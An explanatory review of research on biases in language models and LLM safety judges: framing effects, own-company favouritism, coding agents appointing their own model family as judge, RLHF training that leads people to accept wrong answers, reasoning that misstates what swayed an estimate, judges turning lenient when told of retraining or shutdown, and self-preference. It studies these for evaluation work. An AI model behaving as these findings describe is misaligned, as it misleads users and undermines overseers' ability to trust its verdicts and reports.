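Framing effects are changes in a choice when only its wording changes. In a classic example, people choose between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. They tend to prefer the certain option in this gain wording, but the gamble in a loss wording, which says that 400 people "will die". Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, collected 11,519 model choices on four such scenarios. They wrote each scenario in both wordings, so that the topic could not explain the difference. Loss wording lowered the share of choices for the certain option by between 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 79 points (Llama 4 Maverick).

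Chandramouli and Gernand then let the models read up to four cards of further information before choosing. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. GPT-4.1's improvement is hard to interpret because most of the cards contained reasons against the gamble, which could have led the model to choose the safe option under either wording. The six models are also mostly old, and they answered without reasoning step by step. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues that found framing effects in conversational models but not in reasoning models.

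*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on high-stakes advice and found that restating a probability as a loss or a gain changed the type of recommendation in about a third of matched sets. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were outright reversals. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) comes closest to testing a safety judgement. When models judged whether code contained a vulnerability, framing shifted every model's verdicts in the expected direction. Anchors had less consistent effects. For example, an explicit suggestion that the code was vulnerable made GPT less likely to judge it vulnerable.

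### Answers that favour the model's own values

In all of these tests, the pressure on the answer comes from outside the model. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, looked for pressure from the model's own preferences. One test asks for the most accurate estimate of a quantity such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate is above a threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. A paired prompt swaps the two causes. The threshold is the model's median estimate without any bet, so an unbiased model should land on the "good" side half the time:

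bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means roughly 90% of their estimates were on the good side of the threshold. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, which means 58% of its estimates were. Because the threshold is the same in both versions, any anchoring on it cancels out.

Models often write out their reasoning before answering. In one case, an estimate below 40 million would trigger the donation to the good cause. The summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning starts at 54 million spots and revises the figure to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. It describes 48 million as an honest answer "regardless of how the question is framed". A reader who took this at face value would think the bet had not affected the estimate. The model may be unable to detect the influence rather than hiding it. The shift may also reflect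 sycophancy towards a user who has said which cause is good. When the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would pick the charity, Claude models' estimates still favoured the user, though less strongly.

A more realistic test asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years and mentions that the user is thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Each model gave 21,000 answers. Claude Opus 4.7's average estimate was 6.5 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic than when it was another company. The estimate was 3.2 points lower for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 points lower for Opus 4.6. GPT models did not favour OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was 1.2 points higher when the company was Google.

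A reader who reanalysed the released answers objected that Claude's shift need not come from loyalty to Anthropic. Compared with its own answers when the prompt named no company, Gemini also gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, and its shift was most of the size of Claude's. A model might simply regard Anthropic as a sounder investment and let that colour its forecast. Isolating a preference for one's own company requires a second subtraction:

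own-company effect = Claude's shift when the prompt names Anthropic − a disinterested model's shift when the prompt names Anthropic

If Claude's estimate fell by 5 points and the disinterested model's by 4, loyalty could account for only 1 point. A disinterested model is hard to find. GPT-5.5 treated Anthropic and OpenAI about equally, so the two rivals' models do not give the same baseline, and Google is an investor in Anthropic.

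The same reader pointed out that the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in Opus 4.8's answers varied about fivefold across the three wordings of the question. Asking each version a thousand times gives a precise estimate for those three wordings but little information about others. When the reader treated the three as a sample of possible wordings, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

A co-author replied that more wordings would have tested this variation better, but that other experiments are less ambiguous. In one, a user asks for research on whether to take a less interesting job. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. That difference is harder to explain by the model's view of Anthropic's prospects, although answers from other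 models about the same pairs of companies would also help to identify the cause. There is strong evidence that company names affect Claude's answers, but weaker evidence about why.

Betley and colleagues also asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities, a test relevant to how much freedom a decision procedure should leave. Without tools, the correlation between GPT-5.5's stated preferences and its "random" choices was 0.82. With a clock, it was still 0.53, because the model often decided how to turn the time into a choice only after seeing the time. A coin-flip tool, which has an obvious rule (heads for the first option), reduced the correlation to 0.14.

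### Reviewing code and choosing a supplier

Whether a model favours its own company may depend on the task. *The Quiet Bundling*, a study from the Free Systems newsletter, covers about 3,600 decisions by two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex. In the first experiment, the agents reviewed 25 pieces of Python code under labels that randomly attributed the code to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher marks to code with its own company's label.

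The results were very different when the agents had to choose a supplier. On 25 programming tasks that required a call to an AI model, Claude Code used Anthropic's software in more than 80% of runs, and Codex used OpenAI's in essentially all of them. In a third experiment, the agents designed evaluation systems for fields such as clinical trials, elections and AI safety review. Without a list of candidates, both almost always chose their own company's model as the judge. A developer who asks a coding agent to set up an automated safety check may therefore get a judge from the same model family as the model under test, and that judge may favour the family's outputs.

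The study also tested Opus 4.6 directly, without the Claude Code program. When the prompt recommended a competitor as judge, Opus 4.6 still appointed a Claude model in 92% of runs inside Claude Code but in only 7% outside it. When the prompt described OpenAI's software as better, its use of Anthropic's software fell from 88% inside Claude Code to 16% outside it. The software choice was likely caused by a description of Anthropic's tools that Claude Code supplies to the model, which Opus 4.6 mentioned in its reasoning. The cause of the self-appointments is less clear. Testing the model only outside Claude Code would have missed most of this behaviour, so developers need to test the complete product.

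### When training rewards convincing mistakes

Biased outputs and biased evaluators can make each other worse, because training a model on people's approval favours mistakes they don't notice.

Wen and colleagues tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve, then gave participants three to ten minutes to check each answer. The training made participants more likely to accept wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems, but did not make the models better at the tasks. Those models are now old, and reviewers with more time might have caught more of the mistakes.

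More recently, Parikh ran the cat-name questions on four families of open models whose developers publish versions from successive stages of training. In all four, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant increased agreement with a user's stated choice. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of a stated choice grew from 19 to 42 points at the stage where the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. This fits the idea that training models to win approval also teaches them to agree, but the questions have no right answers, so the result does not replicate Wen and colleagues' finding that people accepted more mistakes.

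Betley and colleagues note that value leakage is also difficult to penalise in training, because an evaluator who sees one answer at a time cannot detect it. An estimate of 36 million giraffe spots, for example, is defensible on its own. The bias is a difference between many answers to one prompt and many answers to the paired prompt. An evaluator could penalise it only by grading answers to both prompts together, and even then it would be unclear which individual answers to mark down.

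### What paired prompts miss

A paired test can find only the biases that someone thought to test for. It also misses any error that appears in the answers to both prompts. If the coding assistant in the earlier example called every dangerous script safe, with or without the developer's opinion, the estimated effect would be zero. A zero can also mean that the model had no strong preference about what the pair tested. GPT models may have shown no own-company bias in the investment question because their preferences don't affect their answers, or because they have no strong preference for OpenAI.

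Sometimes the supposedly irrelevant detail is evidence. A developer who says "I think it's fine" may have written and tested the script, so it would be reasonable to give that opinion some weight. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) addresses this problem for anchoring by presenting the same number as either the output of a random generator or a figure from a reliable source. It is reasonable for an answer to move towards the number only when the source is reliable.

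*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses similar controls for opinions. In one prompt a professor insists that the answer is X, and in another a professor hopes that it is. In a third, the user favours X but admits to being wrong almost every time. If a model moves towards X as much when the professor hopes as when the professor insists, it is not treating the professor's view as evidence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) instead counts only harmful changes, or "regressive" sycophancy, in which pressure from the user turns a correct answer into an incorrect one. This again requires questions with known answers.

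Free-form answers raise a different problem, because someone has to decide what position each one takes. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares a model's neutral assessment of an online post with its reply to the person who wrote it, and uses an LLM judge to classify both. Parikh avoided LLM judges because they might share the trait being measured. Researchers can instead require a yes or no, but one-word answers depend partly on how the prompt demands them.

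## Altered-text and altered-context tests of machine judges

A perturbation test can alter the text a machine judge reviews, for example by adding an apology, or the context, such as the author's name or a sentence about the verdict's consequences. Some verdicts change even when the judge is rerun on unaltered input. Subtracting the share that change on a rerun from the share that change after the alteration gives the excess flips, which are the changes beyond those expected from noise.

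Excess flips differ from the net shift, which is the change in the overall share of unsafe verdicts. Suppose 40 of a judge's 500 verdicts (8%) change after an alteration, against 10 (2%) on a rerun, so excess flips are 6 percentage points. If 20 of the 40 went from "unsafe" to "safe" and 20 went the other way, the net shift is zero, and the judge's overall rate of unsafe verdicts looks stable even though its individual verdicts are unreliable.

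The alteration must also leave the correct verdict unchanged, but researchers often don't have humans check this. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *KNOW THY JUDGE*, did so when they tested four small models that specialise in detecting harmful text. They took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had an LLM rewrite each as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. Fresh human labels matched the original ones for at least 99% of the rewrites. With known correct labels, they could measure missed harm as well as changed verdicts. In the story style, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful answers, up from 12%, and WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%. LLaMA Guard 3 missed slightly fewer. There were only 50 harmful answers, so the largest of these changes amounts to 12 answers.

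### An altered copy or a rival answer

The size of an effect depends heavily on what the judge compares. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from five model families on 576 safety prompts and 2,303 pairs of answers. They varied five features: an apology at the start, an invented source, a closing offer of further help, longer wording with the same meaning, and the order of the two answers. Each judge chose the safer answer or declared a tie.

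In the altered-copy test, the judge compared an answer with a copy of itself that contained the added feature. The right verdict was a tie, and the score is the altered copy's win percentage minus the original's. In the two-model test, the judge compared answers from two models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured how far one model's win rate moved when they altered all of its answers. The table gives results for seven of the judges. Positive numbers mean the judge favoured the apology or the first position.

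| Judge | Apology, altered copy | Apology, two models | Position, same text | Position, two models | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 5 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 0 | −15 | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −11 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 64 | 4 | 66% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −36 | 0 | 62% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 62% |

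As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo preferred an answer with an apology to the same answer without one by a net 97 points, but apologies changed a model's win rate by only 15 points. The apology is the only difference in the altered-copy test, so even a slight preference for it can decide every case. When two answers also differ in safety, a slight preference changes only close verdicts. The altered-copy test therefore detects a preference for apologies well but overstates its practical effect. A 15-point shift can still reverse the ranking of two similar models.

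By contrast, position bias was larger on pairs of different answers than on identical texts for seven of the eleven judges, so a developer who tested only with identical texts could easily miss it. GPT-4o had no position bias on identical texts, probably because it detected that they were identical and declared a tie, but it favoured the second of two different answers by 15 points. Llama 3 8B and Command R were clear exceptions. Both often failed to detect that two texts were identical, yet they showed little or no position bias on different answers.

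The other three features mattered less in the two-model test. Longer wording and the offer of help each moved win rates by no more than 2 points, while an invented source lowered them by up to 8. It may be reasonable for a judge to rate an answer with an invented source as less safe, because a false source can make misinformation more convincing. One of the example answers promotes the chemtrail conspiracy theory, and the altered version attributes the theory to Wikipedia and academic research.

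Noise cannot explain the larger effects. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts on an identical rerun, but those changes mostly cancelled out, and no model's win rate moved by more than 1 point.

Measuring the judges' agreement with human annotators would not have exposed the problem either. Command R Plus had the joint-lowest agreement and hardly reacted to apologies, while GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators more often and reacted to apologies most. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that apologies usually accompany refusals, which are safe. A judge that judged safety only by whether an answer apologised would therefore agree with people on most ordinary answers but fail on those that apologise and then give harmful content.

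### Whether a jury cancels the biases

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined the judges into three juries that decided by majority vote. The best jury consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The researchers chose these models for their robustness or agreement with people, and because some of their biases ran in opposite directions. In the two-model test, for example, Llama 3 70B favoured the first answer by 18 points and Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the second by 16. The jury was much less sensitive to the alterations than individual judges generally were, and it agreed with people 70% of the time, compared with 71% for the best single judge.

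The jury still reacted to apologies and position. Opposite biases can cancel in a vote, but nine of the eleven judges favoured the apology in the altered-copy test, so most juries drawn from them would have a majority that did. The jurors' position biases did not fully cancel either, because Command R Plus also favoured the first answer. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant selected the jurors by their results on the same answers they then used to test the jury.

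### Judges from 2026

All of those judges date from 2023 or 2024. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) suggests that later models resist bias better. On its measure, averaged over twelve kinds of bias, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 35.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.2 (lower is better).

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judges had to choose the better answer, rather than the safer one, in pairs taken from Ye and colleagues' benchmark. Swapping the order of the answers caused excess flips of 37 and 21 points in the 2024 judges, but at most 6 points in the 2026 judges. One of the 2024 judges was the same version of GPT-4o that had shown no position bias on identical texts.

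Other biases have not faded. An emotional tone and invented citations affected the 2026 judges at least as strongly as the older ones. The 2026 judges also penalised padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded. The average effect over twelve tests was between 8.6 and 11.3 points in the 2026 judges and 8.7 in GPT-4o. The newer judges have different biases from GPT-4o but are not less biased overall by this measure.

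Some of these reactions may again be defensible. In the pairs used to test tone and padding, both answers reach the correct result, and the better one is better only because it is clearer. Rewriting it in an angry tone or padding it may remove that advantage. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this for tone and say that only rewrites of equal clarity could show how much of the effect is bias.

The result of a test also depends on which answer contains the altered feature. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. These models tend to penalise citations. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised the median model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. A test that added citations only to the worse answers would have made this bias look like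 good judgement.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) measured style and length effects in five models, but mainly in order to compare ways of reducing them.

### Rewording the policy

Safety judges usually work from a written policy, and its wording can influence them too. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) kept records of AI agents' actions fixed and reworded the policy. Three annotators checked that each rewording preserved the meaning, including the exceptions and the burden of proof. Four small judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, changed up to 9.1% of their verdicts beyond the variation expected from rerunning the same test. Moving exceptions into a section at the start of the policy had the largest effect on three of the four judges.

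For comparison, when Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. They conclude that the judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. The judges seem to have done better than that, because even the smallest effect of a more lenient policy was over three times the largest effect of rewording.

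A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, flipped its verdict no more often when a case was reworded without changing its meaning than when the same text was rerun. Weng and colleagues still classify 31% of its flips as unreasonable because they occurred under such rewordings on unambiguous cases. Given the similar rerun rate, those flips may be noise.

### Telling a judge what its verdict will cause

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when their prompt states what depends on their verdicts. They collected 1,520 answers from three benchmarks. Each answer was safe, subtly harmful, openly harmful or a refusal. Three judges labelled each answer under four system prompts, giving 18,240 judgements. The baseline prompt gave no context. The other three stated that models with low scores would be retrained, that they would be permanently shut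 down, or that models with high scores would reach millions of users.

The largest drop in the share of answers labelled unsafe on the two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, was 9.8 percentage points. It occurred when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B judged subtly harmful answers to HarmBench prompts, labelling 33.1% unsafe at baseline and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned deployment to millions. On WildGuard, the same framing raised the share of subtly harmful answers that this judge labelled unsafe from 34.9% to 37.2%.

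Gupta and colleagues divide the results for these two benchmarks into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, benchmark, answer type and framing. They report that 58 cells moved towards leniency and calculate that this would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Their count includes cells that did not move. In their full results, judges became more lenient in 46 cells, did not change in 10 and became stricter in 16.

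A split of 46 to 16 would still be very unlikely by chance if the cells were independent, but they are not. The three framings share one baseline, so a baseline with unusually many unsafe verdicts would make all three look lenient. The split between the benchmarks is also very uneven:

| Benchmark | Lenient | Unchanged | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |

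Nearly all the evidence for leniency therefore comes from HarmBench. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of between 2.2 and 3.5 points across the two benchmarks, depending on the judge and framing, but averaging the cells in their full results gives smaller falls of between 0.3 and 2.6 points.

Labelling fewer answers as unsafe can also make a judge more accurate. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly labelled 10% of the safe HarmBench answers as unsafe at baseline, but only 7.3% under each of the three framings.

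The stakes study had no control prompt that added an equally long but irrelevant passage. Such a control can change the conclusion. When Lukassen and colleagues told typed decision models that an answer came from, for example, a refugee or a woman, a few verdicts flipped, but calling the author a software engineer had about the same effect. The stakes study also didn't measure how often verdicts changed when the same prompt was rerun, although one of its judges ran at a setting that deliberately adds randomness.

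Gupta and colleagues call the behaviour "evaluation faking" because the judge's reasoning never mentioned the consequences. They searched the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B for a list of keywords and report no match in 4,560 judgements. That is hard to believe, because the list includes ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should appear somewhere in thousands of discussions of dangerous chemicals and other harms. The search may not have worked properly. The full results for this judge also cover only about ten subtly harmful answers from the third benchmark, MT-Bench, instead of 80, although Gupta and colleagues state that every judgement yielded a usable verdict.

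Even a reliable count of zero would show only that the reasoning did not mention the framing. "Faking" implies that the judge formed one opinion and gave another, and the study provides no evidence of that. Gupta and colleagues had expected the deployment framing to make judges stricter, since a lenient verdict could expose millions of people to a harmful model. On HarmBench it made them more lenient, as did the threats of retraining and shutdown. A general reaction to official-sounding context would explain this at least as well as an attempt to protect the model under review. A better test would add a neutral passage of the same length and a passage about harm to users from lenient verdicts. Leaving the consequences of a verdict out of the judge's prompt is a simple precaution, because the judge doesn't need them to assess the answer.

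### Where safety judges disagree

How much judges disagree also depends on the kind of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same answers and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but it can cover more than two judges. On 56 English answers to prompts about violence and similar harms, alpha was 0.60 and raw agreement was 92%. On 300 answers that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, or made automated decisions about people, alpha was −0.04 although raw agreement was 74%.

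One dissenting judge could produce much of this gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the ground that an LLM should not give it, while the other judges mostly accepted it. If five judges accept every answer and a sixth rejects 80%, ten of the fifteen pairs of judges always agree and the five pairs that include the dissenter agree 20% of the time, for an average of 73%. Alpha is about −0.15 in this example, because the judges would agree slightly more often if the same number of rejections were spread among them at random.

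The study has no ground truth, so it cannot show whether Haiku was too strict or the others too lenient. The disagreement may come from different standards rather than errors in applying a shared one. A majority vote would hide the disagreement, since the jury would approve nearly all of the advice even if Haiku were right.

A judge's verdict can also change when an answer is translated. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one answer safe in English but labelled the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings. Across six languages, its safety verdicts on regulated advice agreed 87% of the time, with an alpha of 0.46. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested paraphrases, but some of these made the advice more confident or more cautious, which could reasonably affect its safety.

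Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrower. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether answers to harmful requests contained practically useful harmful content. Its kappa with human labels was 0.86 on that question and 0.91 on whether the answer was a refusal. However, two LLM judges in that study reached a kappa of only 0.67 on harmful content, despite agreeing on 95.2% of cases. The two studies used different judges and answers, so the wording of the question is only one possible reason for the contrast. The contrast is consistent with Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's suggestion that developers ask whether an answer contains a specific kind of harm instead of how safe it is.

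### Searching for unknown biases

Most perturbation tests start with a feature that a researcher already suspects of biasing the judge. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for new ones. A larger "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers to add a feature that might sway a biased judge, such as extra length. The judge under test then chooses between each rewritten answer and a correct one. Whenever it chooses wrongly, it has to explain its choice and then expand on the explanation. The teacher uses these explanations to identify possible biases, such as a preference for new or unusual information.

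To check a candidate bias, the teacher adds the corresponding feature to the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate is added to the list, and the search repeats up to four times. Lai and colleagues found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small models. The added features raised error rates by an average of 6.9 points.

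The number of biases is not very informative, because a feature counts as a bias if it raises the error rate at all. A feature with no real effect would meet that standard about half the time by chance. The average rise in the error rate is probably inflated too, because Lai and colleagues selected the biases and measured their effect on the same benchmark.

Much of the effect may also come from length. In a separate check on two of the models, the rewritten answers raised the error rate by about 21 points, but by only about 2 after truncation to roughly the original length. Cutting off the ending may itself make a wrong answer less attractive. Answers rewritten only to be longer, then truncated in the same way, had error rates about 5 points lower than the other truncated rewrites. This suggests that the other features have a real effect of perhaps 2 to 5 points. The method is useful for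 generating hypotheses, but each bias needs a test on new answers of equal length before anyone relies on it.

Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They generated 6,200 altered pairs, kept the 1,341 on which another model, Qwen3-32B, chose the wrong answer in both orders, and removed 163 after human review. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of the remaining pairs. Because they selected pairs that had already fooled a judge, this figure does not indicate how often GPT-4o errs on ordinary answers.

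### How often the biases matter in use

When only one feature changes and reruns account for the noise, a perturbation test can show that the feature caused the verdict to change. It does not show how often the bias affects real verdicts. That depends first on how common the feature is:

share of verdicts affected = share of cases with the feature × share of those cases in which it changes the verdict

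If 4% of answers contain an apology, and the apology changes 15% of the verdicts on those answers, it changes 0.6% of all verdicts. In a comparison of two models, even a common feature may have little net effect if it appears equally often in both models' answers. The two-model test instead assumes that one model always apologises and that the other's answers are unchanged.

The effect also depends on how many cases are borderline. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, typed decision models changed 30% of verdicts with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those with more than 90%. A benchmark with many borderline answers will therefore show a larger effect than one with mostly clear answers. The averages in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study may also not apply to a service with a different mix of harms, because half of the study's pairs concerned child sexual abuse material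 and only 5% concerned self-harm.

Developers could estimate the real frequency by counting how often the feature occurs in a random sample of the cases their judge receives, and could then remove or add the feature in those same cases. They would need to repeat the count after training a model against the judge, because training could greatly increase the frequency of a feature that the judge rewards.

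## Tests of whether judges favour their own work

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that picks its own model's answer may be favouring itself or may be picking the better answer. Researchers can add an apology to an answer without changing anything else, but they cannot change the author in the same way, because a different author would have written a different answer.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. Because the answers differed in quality, a high ranking for a model's own answers does not by itself show favouritism, and a low one does not rule it out. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also liked its answers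 best. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of competitors, but its answers were the weakest of the eight.

### The same answer before different judges

Ansari and colleagues get round this by comparing the places that different judges give to the same answer:

self-preference = average place from the other seven judges − place from the answer's own model

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible 7. The ranks in this table are calculated from the published win rates and differences.

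| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

Opus could hardly have scored higher, because an answer that the other judges already rank second can rise only one place. So the differences don't reliably show which judge is most biased.

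Scores and ranks can lead to different conclusions about whether a judge favours its own work. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, presumably because it marks everyone's answers harshly. But it still ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competitors.

This design holds the quality of the answer constant, but it doesn't show which judge is right. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol favours one drug for a condition and the other models favour another. It will recommend the drug it favours and then rank that recommendation first. This would look like self-preference even though the judge was applying the same medical assessment both times. Only an independent standard could show which judge is right, and the doctors' review of the answers was incomplete when Ansari and colleagues reported their results.

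### When the judge's own answer is wrong

On questions with known answers, researchers can limit the test to cases in which the judge's own answer is wrong and a rival's is right, so choosing its own answer is a mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this mistake may not be favouritism, because a model that couldn't answer a question will often struggle to grade answers to it too, whoever wrote them.

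They therefore run a second comparison on the same question. The rival's correct answer stays, but a wrong answer from another model replaces the judge's own. The bias is the difference between the two error rates:

excess = share of own wrong answers chosen − share of other models' wrong answers chosen

Suppose a judge got 100 questions wrong. When it compares its answers with correct ones, it picks its own 40 times. When another model's wrong answers replace its own, it picks the wrong answer 34 times. The judge therefore picks its own wrong answers only 6 percentage points more often than another model's. The other 34 points reflect its general difficulty with these questions, but a test without the second comparison might report a self-preference rate of 40%.

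Even the 6-point difference could be due to chance. If the judge was fooled by only its own answer on 12 questions and by only the other model's on 6, the 95% margin of error is about ±8 points. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, it would be less than ±3 points.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier studies, using 37,448 evaluation pairs and the judge's probability of choosing each answer instead of a count of votes. Only 51% of the earlier findings, each for one judge on one dataset, stayed statistically significant. About 10% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. These are some of the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for models, in per cent:

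| Judge | Own wrong answer chosen | Other models' wrong answers chosen | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54 | 51 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62 | 43 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65 | 42 | 23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34 | 40 | −6 |

The largest Qwen2.5 model had a much greater excess than the smallest. Most of the judges in the study are small and nearly all are now old, so the overall figure of 10% may understate the bias of current judges. Losing significance also does not refute a finding. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B had an excess of 9.4 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance but was based on only 29 wrong answers.

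The baseline also assumes that the two wrong answers are equally tempting. This is less of a worry because Roytburg and colleagues got similar but less precise results when they used only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's. If some replacements came from the judge's own model family, a preference for that family would raise the baseline and hide part of the bias.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) excludes models related to the judge from its baseline. In one experiment, twelve models wrote programs and then judged whether each program would pass a set of tests. Running the programs showed which verdicts were correct. GPT-5 wrongly gave a passing verdict on 38% of the tests that its own code failed, compared with an average of 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code failed.

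Part of this twentyfold difference comes from the kinds of mistake involved, because strong programmers leave fewer errors and the ones they leave are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues kept only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed, GPT-5 missed its own failures 5 to 12 times as often as it missed the other model's, depending on the model. Most judges showed much less bias. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for several open models.

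### Answers of equal quality

Most chatbot requests have no answer that a program can check, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score answers from 20 other models to 100 everyday requests. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one twice, with the order swapped the second time, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times.

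LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of these pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19%. For a baseline, Yang and colleagues took pairs written entirely by other models, designated one answer in each, and recorded how often the judge chose it. The baseline was about 43% for LongCat and 42% for Claude, so LongCat chose its own answer 31 points more often than the baseline and Claude 23 points less often. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral.

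Neutrality can be misleading here. Llama 3.2 3B scored almost exactly zero because hardly any of its choices survived a change of order.

The matching is also rough. The two LLM judges' scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 points in over half of cases, so the threshold is smaller than the typical gap between their scores. Human experts agreed with the matching in 80% of the deliberately difficult cases they checked.

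Subtracting the baseline does not seem to remove general preferences for a style, though Yang and colleagues say it does. Either answer in an outside pair can be the nominated one, so the baseline is about half of the choices that stay the same after a swap, whatever style the judge likes. A judge that likes bullet points and fills its own answers with them would still appear to favour itself. Likewise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 may dislike some feature of its own writing rather than disfavour itself as an author. The same model was nearly twice as likely to miss failures in its own code, so no single number describes how a judge treats its own work.

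### The same action in a new conversation

Self-attribution bias is easier to isolate, because researchers can keep the text and the judge the same. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on actions such as writing code and handling email. In the baseline condition, the user presents the action in a new conversation and the judge rates it. In the "previous turn" condition, the action appears as the judge's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the judge produces the action and rates it in a single response.

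One experiment used patches, which are proposed changes to existing code, for real software problems. The judge rated each patch for correctness, and running the project's tests showed whether it worked. The study measured how well the ratings separated correct from incorrect patches with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve):

AUROC = chance that a random correct patch gets a higher rating than a random incorrect one

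An AUROC of 1 means that every correct patch outscores every incorrect one, and guessing would give 0.5. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair. For patches by GPT-5, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared in a previous turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Out of 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect patch, the ratings would put about 1 in the wrong order in a new conversation, 8 after a previous turn and 11 in the same turn.

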